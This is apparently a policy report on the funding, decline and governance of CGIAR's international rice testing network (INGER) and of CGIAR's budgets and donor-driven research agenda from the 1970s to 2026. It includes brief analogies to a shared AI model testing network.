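| Countries supplied | 62 | 49 |

The review panel attributed some of the fall to better targeting, because INGER had begun to send members more of what they asked for. But INGER's funding was also halved for the five years from July 1991, and it had to run fewer trials at fewer sites.

Michael Jackson, who in 1991 took charge of the IRRI centre that housed INGER, calls the UN money the network's "boon and its bane". When it ran out, no other donor was ready to pay as much for as long. IRRI was asking donors to take over a model that UNDP had decided to drop. Jackson (2015), in *Opportunities delayed*, likens this to selling a second-hand car. After a presentation in October 1994, Germany and Switzerland provided $1.5 million, which covered a few years but left the network's long-term funding unsettled.

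By 1998 the network had no coordinator. IRRI was paying for one senior scientist's post and $100,000 in running costs out of its core budget. Trials in Africa had almost stopped. In Latin America, a privately backed regional fund for irrigated rice had taken over part of the work, but it did not serve every country or type of rice land. The steering committee had not met since 1995, and there were fewer tours for young national breeders to visit trials in other countries.

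IRRI wanted to use the cuts to improve the science, and planned new trial designs, fewer sites within each country and stricter screening of lines before they entered trials. The 1998 panel thought the plan rational but found that IRRI had not properly discussed it with national research administrators. The administrators saw only fewer trials and fewer chances for their young breeders, and they blamed a lack of money or unresponsive management. Cutting the steering committee's meetings saved little and removed the obvious place to persuade members to accept the other changes. The panel asked IRRI to meet the national programmes, agree on a design with them and then give it the highest priority.

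In the early 2000s IRRI's board debated whether to close INGER, because donors were cutting their support for the CGIAR centres and management was looking for programmes to drop. Ebrahimali Siddiq, an Indian rice breeder on the board, describes the debate in Rice Today's *A schoolboy at heart*. He argued that INGER cost little, brought large gains and gave IRRI its real visibility in the rice world, and the board kept the network. This is his own recollection, but it suggests that INGER survived partly because of who happened to be on the board.

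IRRI moved INGER into its plant breeding division in 2002. Two years later, the CGIAR Science Council's *Science Council Commentary on the Sixth External Programme and Management Review* reported that the network's work had improved but its funding "remains unsure". Korea, Japan, the Gates Foundation and FAO have since contributed at various times. Without their support, INGER relied mainly on IRRI's unrestricted money, which the institute can spend as it chooses, so it had to compete with IRRI's other work for funding. The Science Council also noted that donors were gradually replacing unrestricted money with restricted grants.

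### Fewer lines and less data

Jackson and Lettington thought that uncertainty over ownership was making rice scientists more reluctant to share breeding lines, although they also blamed lower funding for the network's decline. Before the 1980s hardly any country allowed patents on plants, and breeders exchanged lines without much thought about who owned them. Governments later began to pass laws protecting plant varieties, and the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect in December 1993.

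Research leaders from 15 major rice-producing countries responded with an informal code of conduct for exchanging seed. It gave national representatives most of the seats on a new advisory council for INGER and required the network to be open about all its activities. Andi Hasanuddin, the Indonesian official who presented the code, acknowledged that it would be hard to enforce.

Members contributed fewer lines despite the code. In 1998 the trials still contained more lines from national breeders than from IRRI. In 2015 the acting coordinator, Bert Collard, told Rice Today that concerns over intellectual property had led many members to submit fewer lines or none. Often they only received material, most of it from IRRI.

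INGER's rules help explain this. Breeders who submit a line allow every other member to use it, including for profit. IRRI does not require them to contribute in order to receive seed, so they lose nothing by withholding a line. IRRI has taken DNA fingerprints of national lines to ease the worry about ownership. A fingerprint can help a country show that someone else's variety descends from its line, but it does not entitle the country to a share of the profits.

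IRRI still sends out large quantities of seed, but there is a problem with what comes back. CGIAR reports that the institute distributed 830,990 rice samples between 2007 and January 2025, counting INGER and every other route.

Members also return less data from the trials. A breeder who walks through the plots at harvest can see which lines did best and take them home. Filling in the data sheets after that mostly helps breeders in other countries. Collard called the data a key pillar of INGER's past success and expected it to matter more as the climate changes.

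Some of the trials may have been too much work for the breeders who ran them. Jackson recalls breeders telling him privately that the large sets of rice lines were a burden, and he thought most of the lines were unsuitable for the places where they had to be tested. In the early 1990s he proposed running precise trials at a limited number of well-studied sites, with careful weather records. Colleagues in genetics had advised him that using more than about twenty sites would add little. IRRI would use the results to predict which lines suited which conditions, and each breeder would get a smaller, better-chosen set.

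IRRI did not adopt his plan, and he blames institutional politics, vested interests and unimaginative leadership. He is defending his own idea, though FAO's 1998 review endorsed broadly similar reforms. The plan would also have had a drawback for members. Breeders value seeing a wide range of unfamiliar plants in their own fields, and a prediction from twenty sites elsewhere is a poor substitute if their conditions are unusual.

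For the fortieth anniversary, IRRI's breeders discussed other ways to keep the network going: charging members the full cost, charging companies and advanced research institutes joining fees, rewarding breeders whose lines others used most, and offering access to IRRI's best material as an incentive to contribute. Full charges would have been hardest on countries such as Nepal and Myanmar, which had gained the most and were least able to replace the service. A reward for returning data is more promising, since even a programme with no lines of its own can fill in a data sheet. For now, INGER still distributes seed free to public bodies.

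### Its present state and proposed repairs

The most recent assessment, *Strengthening global rice germplasm sharing* (Fan, Ramaiah and colleagues, 2025), finds the network active in more than 80 countries but chronically underfunded. Seed-sharing laws and plant-health requirements differ between countries, so sending one line to ten countries can mean satisfying ten sets of rules. INGER also mainly handles nearly finished lines. Breeders have no comparable system for getting genebank samples or pre-breeding lines, which carry a useful trait but need years more work before farmers could grow them.

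Fan and colleagues point to several efforts that could help. CGIAR's GreenPass initiative deals with plant-health clearance, and the regional agreement Seeds Without Borders makes it easier to move varieties between member countries. A proposed change to the standard transfer agreement would allow "direct use" of genebank material. Their own proposal is a single platform for everything from genebank samples to finished lines.

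Simpler clearance paperwork would remove obstacles, but it would not give a breeder who fears losing control of a line any reason to submit it. A broader platform would give strong breeding programmes more reason to take part, but it would also cost more to run. The network has struggled to pay for its present work and would need secure funding before it took on more.

An AI testing network could copy INGER's basic design, in which local teams run a common set of tests under their own conditions and use a shared scoring guide. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Nepali, just as a rice line that thrives in the Philippines may fail in Nepal. Governments have already tried joint tests in several languages. An AI network would probably also have INGER's problem with contributions. A ministry could use the shared tests to decide which system to buy, then keep its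 results and its best questions to itself. The temptation to hold back may be stronger than in rice, because publishing a good question can spoil it as a test. A network could require members to return results from one round before receiving the next round's tests, but it would have to adopt that rule at the start, while members still had something to gain by agreeing to it.

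## CGIAR's budget from 1971 to 2026

All of CGIAR's income, like that of its rice testing network, depends on what a few donors decide to give. In 1971, sixteen donors committed $20.2 million to the four original centres, or about $100 million in 2016 prices. Alston and colleagues put average spending at $153 million a year in 1972–76 and $409 million in 1982–86, also in 2016 dollars. According to CGIAR (1994), a discussion paper written by CGIAR's secretariat when money was running short, funding was so plentiful in the early years that the centres planned only one year ahead.

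Growth then stalled for about twenty years. Spending averaged $500 million a year in 1992–96 and $509 million in 2002–05, although CGIAR had added six centres in the 1980s and 1990s. The world food crisis of the late 2000s led donors to give more. Total funding nearly doubled from $566 million in 2007 to a peak of $1,079 million in 2014, then fell to $838 million in 2017, again in 2016 dollars. Spending in 2018 was $824 million.

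### The crisis of 1993–94

For 1993, CGIAR's members approved $264.4 million of core programmes, the research they had agreed on together. They gave $235 million, 11 per cent less, according to CGIAR's financial report for that year. The centres cut their staff by 10 per cent and still had to draw on their reserves.

India Environment Portal's *Equal rights* attributes much of the fall to the United States, which gave $6.5 million less than in 1992. Canada, Sweden and Britain each cut more than $2 million. The US cut another $8 million in 1994, and CGIAR reported that the centres faced a 10 per cent drop in real resources after a 6 per cent drop the year before. Members also decided to close two institutes, a livestock disease laboratory in Nairobi and a banana research network in France. The laboratory merged with another centre in 1995.

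In 1992 the members told the centres to assume core funding of $270 million a year by 1998, a modest target that would roughly have kept pace with inflation. Pledges fell so far short that the plan failed in 1994, its first year.

The secretariat blamed annual pledging. Research took eight to ten years to produce results, but donors met to pledge barely two months before each budget year began. They often didn't say which centres would get the money, and some later gave less than they had promised. The secretariat thought donors should commit to a broad level of funding for ten years, pledge specific amounts three to five years ahead, and allocate the money at the start of each year.

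The World Bank helped to end the emergency. By October 1994 other donors had committed an extra $20.1 million, which released $10.1 million from the Bank's emergency allocation and covered the full 1994 programme, according to CGIAR's record of the meeting. CGIAR reports that the centres had $343.5 million in 1995 and resumed spending at their normal rate. The annual totals understate the crisis because the rescue came ten months into 1994, after the centres had dismissed staff and ended programmes.

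### Who pays

In 2017 five funders provided 45 per cent of CGIAR's $812 million in funding (2016 dollars). The US government gave 18.5 per cent, the Gates Foundation 12.0, Britain 6.1, the Netherlands 4.4 and the World Bank 3.9. Funding was even more concentrated in 1972, when the ten largest donors gave 91 per cent of the total, compared with 60 per cent in 2017.

Low- and middle-income countries, which CGIAR exists to serve, gave 8.5 per cent of CGIAR's funding in 2017. Nearly two-thirds of that came from Mexico and India. The US gave more than twice as much as all of these countries combined.

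Poverty explains only part of this. Middle-income countries as a group now spend more on public agricultural research than rich countries do, but China and Brazil have given CGIAR little. CGIAR's fundraising was also at fault. The 1994 paper admits that CGIAR had focused almost entirely on its traditional donors and had done little to seek money from developing countries, though eight of them were already contributing.

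### The pooled budgets for 2025 to 2027

Pooling has not stopped CGIAR's budget from fluctuating. In December 2024 CGIAR adopted a pooled budget of $344.0 million for 2025 (CGIAR, 2024). It hoped to raise $4 billion from all sources over three years and to reach $2 billion a year by 2030. In December 2025 it estimated that it had spent $264.4 million that year, 23 per cent less than planned, and set the baseline for 2026 at $221.1 million (CGIAR, 2025).

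The totals include some money besides new contributions to Windows 1 and 2. The 2025 plan, for example, included $32.6 million left over from 2024. New contributions alone fell by a third between the two budgets.

| $ million | 2025 plan | 2025 estimate | 2026 baseline, December 2025 | 2026 revision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pooled contributions | 300.6 | – | 201.7 | – |
| Total pooled budget | 344.0 | 264.4 | 221.1 | – |
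| Research programmes | 288.7 | 219.6 | 177.0 | 229.1 |
| of which crop breeding | 51.8 | 36.0 | 21.6 | 35.3 |
| of which genebanks | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |

The last column comes from slides that CGIAR (2026) presented to its funders in June. By these figures, the research programmes will have slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, so the collapse that the December baseline implied did not happen. But a breeding programme can hardly plan its next crosses when its budget goes from $51.8 million to $36.0 million, then to $21.6 million and back to $35.3 million within sixteen months. For 2027, CGIAR has assumed the same $201.7 million in new contributions as in the 2026 baseline.

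Funders had earmarked $93.6 million of that $201.7 million, or 46 per cent. Most of the earmarked money came through Window 2, which ties it to a named programme, so managers cannot move it to fill a gap elsewhere. Window 2 also supplied $46 million of the $52 million that CGIAR added in April, including nearly all the extra money for breeding. Window 2 now makes up 61 per cent of the programme budget, up from 52 per cent in December. The recovery therefore depended on which programmes funders chose to support.

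### Why a cautious budget can still fall short

CGIAR sorts expected contributions by how firm they are and discounts the weaker ones based on what funders have actually paid in the past. The new contributions for 2026 broke down as follows.

| Status in November 2025 | Amount, $ million | Counted at | In the budget, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 30.6 | 100% | 30.6 |
| Committed in writing, in dollars | 48.5 | 100% | 48.5 |
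| Committed in writing, other currencies | 5.7 | 96% | 5.4 |
| Pledged, in dollars | 5.7 | 95% | 5.4 |
| Pledged, other currencies | 110.7 | 91% | 100.8 |
| Under discussion, with no firm pledge | 12.9 | 85% | 11.0 |
| Total | 214.1 | | 201.7 |

CGIAR deducts 4 per cent for exchange rate risk and 5 per cent for the chance that a funder pays less than it pledged. The discounts removed only $12.4 million in total, or 6 per cent. The Netherlands and the Gates Foundation had paid $30.6 million in advance, but 58 per cent of the new money in the budget had no written commitment.

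Discounts of this kind work well for many small, unrelated risks. If ten funders each pledge $10 million and each has a 95 per cent chance of paying, the expected total is $95 million. There is a 60 per cent chance that all ten pay, and if one drops out the total is $90 million, so the budget is far off only if several drop out. If one funder instead pledges $40 million and six pledge $10 million each, the expected total is still $95 million, but only $60 million remains if the large funder leaves. CGIAR's income looks more like the second case. The risks are also related, since several governments may cut aid in the same year, as they did in 1993.

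CGIAR applied an 8.5 per cent discount to the contributions it had identified for 2025, but spending fell short by 23 per cent. It had also counted on $43.3 million from funders that had made no pledge. For 2026 it relied on far less unpledged money but reduced the discount from 20 per cent to 15, an odd choice after the 2025 shortfall. The April revision then showed that the 2026 baseline had been too low because it had not allowed for a large rise in funding.

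Late payment causes trouble for centres because they pay salaries from January, while some funders pay much later. On 10–11 December 2025, Switzerland committed $15.5 million for 2025, according to CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025).

### How much money stays outside the pool

CGIAR charges a 2 per cent levy on Window 3 and bilateral grants to help pay for its central organisation, and it expected the levy to raise $9.7 million in 2026. If the full rate applies to every grant, that implies $485 million in funding outside the pool, and pooled contributions would be about 29 per cent of new funding.

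The inferred figure is probably too low. CGIAR forecast $780 million in funding outside the pool for 2025. A 2 per cent levy on that would raise $15.6 million, but that year's budget included only $9.8 million. Part of the difference arises because CGIAR based the 2025 levy on grants from 2023, but this would explain all of it only if outside funding had grown by almost 60 per cent in two years. Some grants may be exempt or pay less, or the forecast may have been too high. A CGIAR working group spent part of 2025 reviewing how to calculate the levy, which suggests that CGIAR was not satisfied with it.

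If $780 million is right, the pool's share in 2026 is about 21 per cent. Either way, the centres receive most of their money through separate agreements. Even if the 2025 forecasts for pooled and outside funding had been met, the total of about $1,081 million would only have matched the 2014 peak, before adjusting for nine years of inflation.

### What a sudden cut does to slow research

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) spent about $150 million a year on agricultural science until the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. Pulitzer Center's *For the World's Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026) reports that seventeen laboratories at American universities had received about a third of that money, and that all but one were ordered to stop work. A laboratory in Illinois that was developing dozens of soybean varieties for West African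 farmers closed and laid off 30 people. These laboratories were not part of CGIAR, but they did similar work, and USAID funded both.

The loss of US money left a $60 million gap in the budget of CIMMYT, CGIAR's maize and wheat centre in Mexico. In November 2025 the State Department promised $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence, after Mexican officials expressed concern that China might offer support if the centre moved closer to it. Francisco Bencosme, who had led USAID's China policy, pointed out that nobody could count on the same money the next year. In January 2026 congressional negotiators agreed on a spending bill with $175 million for agricultural research, more than USAID had been spending, but the Illinois laboratory had already lost its staff by then.

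The damage from a funding gap depends on what the centre can keep going. If breeders can store their seed safely and keep their team together, they lose little except time. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a two-year delay lowers the present value of a variety's benefits by about 9 per cent. If the team breaks up, its successors may have to start the selection again, which would waste most of the earlier spending.

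Crop diseases must be monitored every season. An executive at Bayer, the world's largest seed and farm chemicals supplier, told Pulitzer Center that the whole industry relies on CIMMYT to catch new diseases early. Philip Pardey, one of Alston's co-authors, expects cuts made now to affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s. A government that cuts research therefore saves money immediately, but the harm to productivity appears long after it leaves office.

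Other centres have been using up their reserves. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, which combines two CGIAR centres, took in $177 million in 2025 and carried out $188 million of work. The Alliance's *Finances* puts its reserves at $38 million, enough for about 86 days. CGIAR has also cut its independent evaluation service by 28 per cent against its earlier plan for 2026 and 2027. The service will produce fewer studies of whether the research works, at a time when CGIAR needs evidence to persuade donors.

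An AI testing team would be even more vulnerable to a funding gap. Seed keeps for years in cold storage, but a test left unused for two years may be too easy for the newest models. The evaluators would probably have found other jobs by then, perhaps at the companies whose models they used to test.

### Longer pledges and larger reserves

In 1994 the secretariat suggested that donors negotiate total funding for five years at a time, as governments do at shorter intervals for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. CGIAR has never adopted this for the whole system, but some funders make multi-year pledges of their own. In December 2025 Norway committed 264 million kroner for 2026–28. The centres can plan around that commitment, although they still bear the exchange rate risk.

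A longer funding promise can still be small, and it is not always binding. In 2015 the World Bank cut its annual grant from $50 million to $30 million and promised the smaller sum for only three more years. The Hagstrom Report's *World Bank continues CGIAR funding only after U.S. push to maintain it* says the Bank agreed to that only after 46 American farm groups and two senior senators lobbied for it. In August 2025 the US administration cancelled money that Congress had already approved for the university laboratories. Multi-year pledges protect research from the routine uncertainty of annual budgeting, but they protect it much less from a government that has decided to withdraw.

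Reserves can help with late payments and small shortfalls. CGIAR's Liquidity and Stabilization Fund mostly advances money to programmes early in the year, but it can also cover gaps. The fund held $124.3 million at the start of 2024 and was forecast to hold $37.5 million at the end of 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the decline came in 2024, before the US cuts, so CGIAR entered 2025, the worst year, with much smaller reserves.

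The fund's rules normally limit withdrawals to $10 million a year, less than 5 per cent of the 2026 pooled budget. If pooled income falls by more than a fifth, CGIAR's board can ask the funders' council to allow more. But the fund holds only about $40 million, which would not cover the $99 million drop in new contributions between the 2025 and 2026 budgets.

An outside backer can serve the same purpose as a reserve, but its terms can encourage or discourage other fundraising. Until 1993 the World Bank filled gaps in the centres' core budgets. CGIAR's secretariat saw that this discouraged fundraising, because a centre that found more core money elsewhere got less from the Bank. Centres gained by describing core work as a special project, because they could then keep both the project money and the Bank's money. The 1994 rescue reversed the incentive by releasing the Bank's money only after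 other donors had given more.

### A levy and new sources of money

CGIAR takes a 2 per cent levy on all grants, so funders of separate projects also contribute to shared costs. The levy was to raise $13.7 million in 2026, of which $4.0 million came from the pool itself. The levy pays for part of the central organisation, not for shared research. To make up the $99 million drop in pooled contributions, CGIAR would have to charge a further 20 per cent on $485 million of grants made outside the pool, or 13 per cent on $780 million.

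In 1994 the secretariat suggested a charge of around 40 per cent, partly to make separate projects less attractive. At that rate, funders might take their projects elsewhere. A charge also raises less money when grants fall, so it cannot stabilise total funding. It is a fair way to share overheads, and a modest rate is more likely to last.

CGIAR has also looked for money outside government aid. Its *Final Report Working Group on Innovative Finance Modalities* (2025) assesses ways of raising about $100 million. One proposal, CGIAR Impact Ventures, would sell services and license inventions to companies. Under another, CGIAR would earn money by checking the quality of carbon credits in a deal between Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates. At the suggested $1 to $3 a tonne, 13 million credits would bring in $13 million to $39 million in total, but the parties were still negotiating the price.

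Both would take years to build up, and licensing could conflict with CGIAR's purpose if poorer users had to pay. The working group acknowledges this and wants safeguards for access. New donors also often fund projects of their own choosing. Google's $10 million grant, for example, is for AI tools in agricultural research. CGIAR concedes in its 2026 budget that donors outside government aid are slow to find and mostly support work outside the shared programmes. Larger contributions from middle-income countries would be more useful, especially if they went into Window 1, though the dispute over CIMMYT shows that rival governments may object to one another's contributions.

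### The endowment for seed banks

An endowment is the only one of these remedies that a donor cannot later withdraw. The Crop Trust, a separate organisation that supports seed collections, invests its endowment and spends the returns. Donors had paid in $302.3 million by 30 June 2026, including $83.2 million from Germany and $81.5 million from the United States (Crop Trust, 2026). The US money stayed in the fund while the US government was cancelling grants elsewhere.

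CGIAR's working group expects an endowment to yield between 2 and 4 per cent a year, or $6 million to $12 million on the $302.3 million that donors have paid in. The investments may now be worth more or less than that sum. Covering the pooled budget of CGIAR's genebanks, $26.5 million a year, would take an endowment of about $880 million at a 3 per cent yield.

The Crop Trust therefore still relies on money from outside its endowment. It spent $21 million in 2025 (Crop Trust, *finance and investment*). Over the years, its donors have given more for time-limited projects ($360.1 million) than for the endowment. More than half of the project money came from CGIAR's funders' council.

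CGIAR also protects the genebanks within its annual budget by setting aside their $26.5 million before it divides the rest of Window 1. When the forecast of earmarked money for the genebanks fell by $1.6 million between December and April, CGIAR made up the difference from Window 1. This is quicker than building an endowment, but it leaves less money for the other programmes. In the December baseline, the total programme budget was 19 per cent below its 2025 level, and the budget for programmes other than genebanks was 22 per cent below.

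Seed banks suit an endowment because their costs are fairly steady and they must never close. To replace all the new pooled contributions in its 2026 baseline, CGIAR would need an endowment of about $6.7 billion paying out 3 per cent a year, far more than donors have been willing to set aside. An AI testing network could more realistically seek an endowment for a small permanent staff and the upkeep of its tests, and raise money for larger studies as needed.

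## Who set CGIAR's research agenda

CGIAR's donors decide how much money it receives, and they have gradually come to decide most of what it studies. Agenda capture occurs when funders' separate preferences, rather than an institution's own scientific priorities, determine its research. This can happen even when no donor is dominant or has a bad motive.

The fullest study of how this happened is the 2003 evaluation by the World Bank's Operations Evaluation Department, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its managers. The Bank was CGIAR's largest donor and a Bank vice president chaired the partnership, so the evaluators were partly judging their own employer, and they blamed it for some of the problems.

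### What changed between 1992 and 2001

Restricted money rose from 36 per cent of CGIAR's funding in 1992 to 57 per cent in 2001, while total contributions fell by 1.8 per cent a year after inflation. These figures imply that the money CGIAR could spend freely fell by about 43 per cent after inflation over the nine years.

The evaluators used CGIAR's definition, which counts money as restricted if the donor ties it to a research programme, a region or a project. Choosing one centre over another does not count, so the figures understate how much donors steered research. In 2001 the World Bank restricted none of its contribution, while Canada and the Netherlands restricted 31 per cent, the United States 43 per cent, Britain 95 per cent and the European Commission 96 per cent. Without the Bank's money, the restricted share of overall funding would have been about 65 per cent.

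Spending moved away from plant breeding and other work on farm productivity. The last column below shows what each annual rate adds up to over nine years.

| Type of work | Change per year, after inflation | Change over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Raising productivity | −6.5% | −45% |
| Strengthening national research | −0.8% | −7% |
| Saving biodiversity | +2.7% | +27% |
| Protecting the environment | +3.1% | +32% |
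| Improving policies | +3.1% | +32% |

These categories are rough, because the centres kept their own accounts and some research on soil or farm policy also raises yields. One chapter of the evaluation dates the fall in productivity research from 1994 instead of 1992, which would make the total drop 38 per cent. Funding by centre shows a similar shift, however. It fell by 3.3 per cent a year at the five centres that specialised in particular crops or other commodities, and rose by 4.2 per cent a year at the four that specialised in natural resources.

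### From filling gaps to matching donors

CGIAR's scientific committee, the Technical Advisory Committee, recommended how much money each centre and programme should get. Donors could ignore this advice, but the World Bank gave it some force by using its own contribution to fund the parts of the committee's plan that other donors had not paid for.

After the funding crisis of 1993–94, the World Bank stopped filling gaps in the centres' funding and began matching other donors' contributions. Gap-filling had discouraged fundraising and made it hard for the Bank to withdraw from a weak centre. But under matching, the Bank's money followed the other donors' choices, even when these differed from the committee's.

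Suppose the committee wants to spend 50 on breeding and 50 on the environment. Other donors give 50 in total, and the Bank has another 50. The other donors then move 10 from breeding to the environment.

| Bank's rule | Other donors give (breeding, environment) | Bank adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling, before the move | 20, 30 | 30, 20 | 50, 50 |
| Gap-filling, after the move | 10, 40 | 40, 10 | 50, 50 |
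| Matching, before the move | 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 40, 60 |
| Matching, after the move | 10, 40 | 10, 40 | 20, 80 |

When the donors move 10 out of breeding, the totals stay the same under gap-filling, but the breeding budget falls by 20 under matching.

The Bank actually contributed much less than in this example, about 13 per cent of the total in 2001. If it had distributed that money in proportion to other donors' gifts, each dollar they moved would have shifted only about 15 cents of the Bank's money. The greater loss was that the Bank no longer used its money to correct for other donors' choices, as it could previously have done up to the full amount of its contribution.

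A second rule change made the first one matter more. CGIAR had separated its "core" research, which the committee ranked highly, from "complementary" projects that individual donors wanted. Under Ismail Serageldin, who became chairman in 1994, CGIAR combined the two in a single "agreed research agenda" to encourage centres to raise more money. As a result, a project that the committee had thought unimportant could also attract the Bank's money. Serageldin told the evaluators that he had wanted programmes to determine the budget, but his rules worked against that aim.

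The new rules cannot explain all of the rise in restricted money, most of which came after 1998, at least four years after the Bank changed its formula. The evaluators list other causes, including voters in some donor countries who disliked the Green Revolution, the growth of environmental campaigning around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and weak national research systems that left local work undone.

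They also concede that the money that went to environmental and policy research might never have gone to breeding. If donors would otherwise have given nothing, those projects took little away from breeding. But a centre has limited staff and laboratories, and a project whose grant covers only its direct costs leaves less of both for breeding. By 2001 the 16 centres were running more than 300 donor-funded programmes, and scientists were spending more of their time negotiating with donors and reporting to them.

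The clearest harm was to the genebanks. CGIAR held about 600,000 seed and plant samples that breeders everywhere might need, but donors were unwilling to pay the running costs. The collections depended on a shrinking supply of unrestricted money, and an unknown amount of material deteriorated. An AI testing network would also have work that everyone relies on but few funders would choose to support, such as replacing leaked test questions and rerunning old tests on new models.

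### Whether the change of direction was a mistake

The World Bank's management accepted most of the evaluation but called the claim that CGIAR had lost focus "potentially too sweeping". It replied that CGIAR had started working on natural resources 12 to 15 years earlier, on the advice of several outside panels and with the support of both funders and the countries it served. But management agreed that some donors' pet projects had drawn centres away from their core research.

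The environmental problems were also real, because the Green Revolution's radical changes to farming had put new pressure on soil and water. The evaluators thought CGIAR was right to respond. Environmental research can also improve work on productivity. One study of rice farmers in Côte d'Ivoire found that the typical farmer looked much less efficient when researchers ignored natural conditions than when they accounted for them. With those conditions included, the typical farmer was getting nearly as much as possible from the land. A government relying on the less complete analysis might spend money teaching farmers methods they already knew.

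The evaluators' stronger complaint was that much of the environmental research was too local. A study of one watershed may help the villages around it but be of little use in another country, and national researchers could often do it more cheaply. The evaluators also found little evidence of the research's effects, because hardly anyone had measured them. This lack of evidence is a reason to evaluate the work before expanding it, but it does not show that the work failed. Breeding has an advantage when compared with environmental research because economists have studied its returns for decades.

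Some restrictions did little damage. The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, distinguished between tying money to a project and asking that it benefit Africa. A donor that sets a broad priority, such as benefiting Africa, still lets scientists decide how to meet it. The evaluators' 57 per cent includes both kinds of restriction, so it is a better measure of the limits on CGIAR's freedom than of the harm they caused.

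Bank management agreed to phase out matching and to base its contributions on strategic priorities and each centre's performance. It also agreed to press other donors for less restricted money, though it could not make them comply.

### Why members kept rejecting reform

Three of CGIAR's founding principles made the problem hard to fix: donor sovereignty, the centres' autonomy, and decision by consensus, which gave every member an effective veto. They had worked well when CGIAR had four centres and fewer than twenty donors. By 2003 it had 62 members and 16 centres, with about 220 centre board members in total.

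In 1998 an outside panel proposed a legal body with a central board. CGIAR's members rejected the central board in 1999 as too "top-down". The panel had made 29 recommendations and 104 sub-recommendations, many of them too vague to act on. Other donors thought the review's $1.2 million cost was excessive and would not share it, so the World Bank paid it in full.

In 2000 the centres' directors and board chairs proposed their own version, a federation that would also have legal status and a central board. It would raise money, handle patents and take over some of the scientific committee's planning. A few important donors opposed it because they would have lost influence over strategy and over how the centres accounted for their money. The members rejected the federation as too "bottom-up", within two years of rejecting the earlier central body as too top-down.

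Mergers met the same kind of resistance. In the evaluators' survey, 79 per cent of respondents favoured consolidating the centres, although only a third of the 235 people surveyed replied, and most of those who did were insiders. But host countries, donors, directors and scientists tended to defend their own centre. The harm from losing it would fall on them, while the benefits of a simpler system would be spread among all the members.

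Opponents of mergers found some support in the one large merger they could cite, which combined two livestock centres in Africa in the mid-1990s. It saved about $1.2 million in administrative costs in 1998, but some people put the value of the research lost during the transition at up to $35 million, a figure others dispute. The merged centre's funding then fell by about 10 per cent, although the scientific committee had recommended an increase. The evaluators still thought the merger had produced a stronger institution.

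A reform team appointed in 2000 drew the lesson that it should avoid fights, so it looked for "quick wins" and left mergers out of its plan. CGIAR gained an Executive Council, which could prepare decisions more efficiently than a meeting of all the members. It also began to replace the Technical Advisory Committee, which had once kept donors' preferences in check, with a weaker Science Council. The new council was to focus on research quality and have little or no say over priorities and budgets.

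The team's other main idea was the Challenge Programs, large partnerships on subjects such as water and nutrition. These brought in universities and national researchers, but donors announced large sums for particular programmes before the scientific review was complete. It is hard for reviewers to reject a proposal that donors have already promised to fund.

### The pooled fund and One CGIAR

In December 2008 CGIAR's members agreed on a more thorough change that would separate the funders from the centres. The funders would pool their money, and the centres would use it to carry out research under a joint strategy. The centres formed a consortium in April 2010, and it gained the status of an international organisation in 2012, 14 years after the outside panel had called for a legal body. In 2016 the centres and funders replaced this arrangement with a council of funders and a central organisation,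 according to the *CGIAR 2019 Performance Assessment* (2020) by MOPAN, a network of 19 governments that assesses the international bodies they fund.

The reforms solved the legal problem and gave CGIAR a common strategy and a common fund, but donors still directed most of their money themselves, through Window 3 and bilateral grants.

MOPAN's assessors reviewed 105 documents, interviewed 50 people and groups, and surveyed partners of the centres. The first strength they list is CGIAR's ability to respond to donor priorities and changing conditions. The 2003 evaluators had seen responsiveness to donors as the central problem. Both findings can be true, since an institution that adapts quickly to its funders will please them but may neglect its own priorities. However, most of MOPAN's member governments also fund CGIAR, so they had reason to value this responsiveness.

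MOPAN also warned of a vicious circle in which CGIAR had to keep reforming to win its funders' trust but needed longer-term, steadier funding to carry out the reforms. The centres varied in size and ability, and even small changes were slow and expensive.

In November 2019 the funders' council backed One CGIAR, a plan to bring the centres under a common board and management, with a shared research programme and more pooled money. Members had rejected much of this twenty years earlier. The centres remained separate legal bodies, though, and donors could still pay them directly.

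CGIAR's current research portfolio, which runs from 2025 to 2030, has eight science programmes, another programme for spreading results, and three "accelerators". CGIAR's strategy also sets five "impact areas", which range from climate and biodiversity to jobs and gender equality. Almost any funder can find something to support in a list this long, but the list is little help in deciding what to cut when money is short. A central office can therefore produce a sprawling agenda as easily as a group of donors can, especially if it depends on those donors for its income.

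The share of restricted money has continued to grow. The Food Security Leadership Council (FSLC) estimates that only about a third of CGIAR's funds now go to shared work. Some of that third would also count as restricted under the definition used in 2001, because many donors choose the programme. CGIAR's 2026 budget implies that only 11 to 16 per cent of new funding is pooled and free of any earmark. The restricted share would then be 84 to 89 per cent, or somewhat less if some donors give centres general support outside the pool.

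### The dispute over foundations and central control

Private foundations have influenced CGIAR from the beginning, because Rockefeller and Ford created its first four centres. Disputes over their influence intensified in 2002, when the Syngenta Foundation joined. Its parent company sells seed and pesticides and had an interest in genetically modified crops. CGIAR's committee of non-governmental organisations suspended its own participation, partly over the Syngenta Foundation's entry and partly because it believed the maize centre in Mexico was refusing to acknowledge contamination by modified maize.

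Supporters of such ties could point to golden rice, which is genetically modified to provide a source of vitamin A. About 70 patents held by 32 companies and universities covered the technology. Syngenta obtained the commercial rights and in return let poor farmers receive the rice royalty-free. A public institute that refused to deal with companies would have struggled to use the technology. The World Bank's evaluators wanted CGIAR to make such deals, but under a common policy and with rules on conflicts of interest.

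The Gates Foundation became the main target of criticism during the One CGIAR reform. In July 2020 the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems, a group of researchers and advocates, argued in an open letter that a few large funders, including the foundation, were driving the merger, and that the countries and farmers it was meant to serve had too little say in it. Such critics also fear that a single board would favour new seed and technology over ecological farming and local knowledge. With independent centres, at least some directors could resist a powerful funder.

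Calls for a stronger central body predate the foundation's prominence in CGIAR. The 1998 panel, the centres' own directors and the 2003 evaluators all wanted one that could negotiate over patents and set priorities. African governments had jointly asked for fewer centres because dealing with 16 was expensive. Defenders can also note that the US government was a larger donor in 2017, and that the foundation would have more control over a private contract with one centre than over money in a shared fund.

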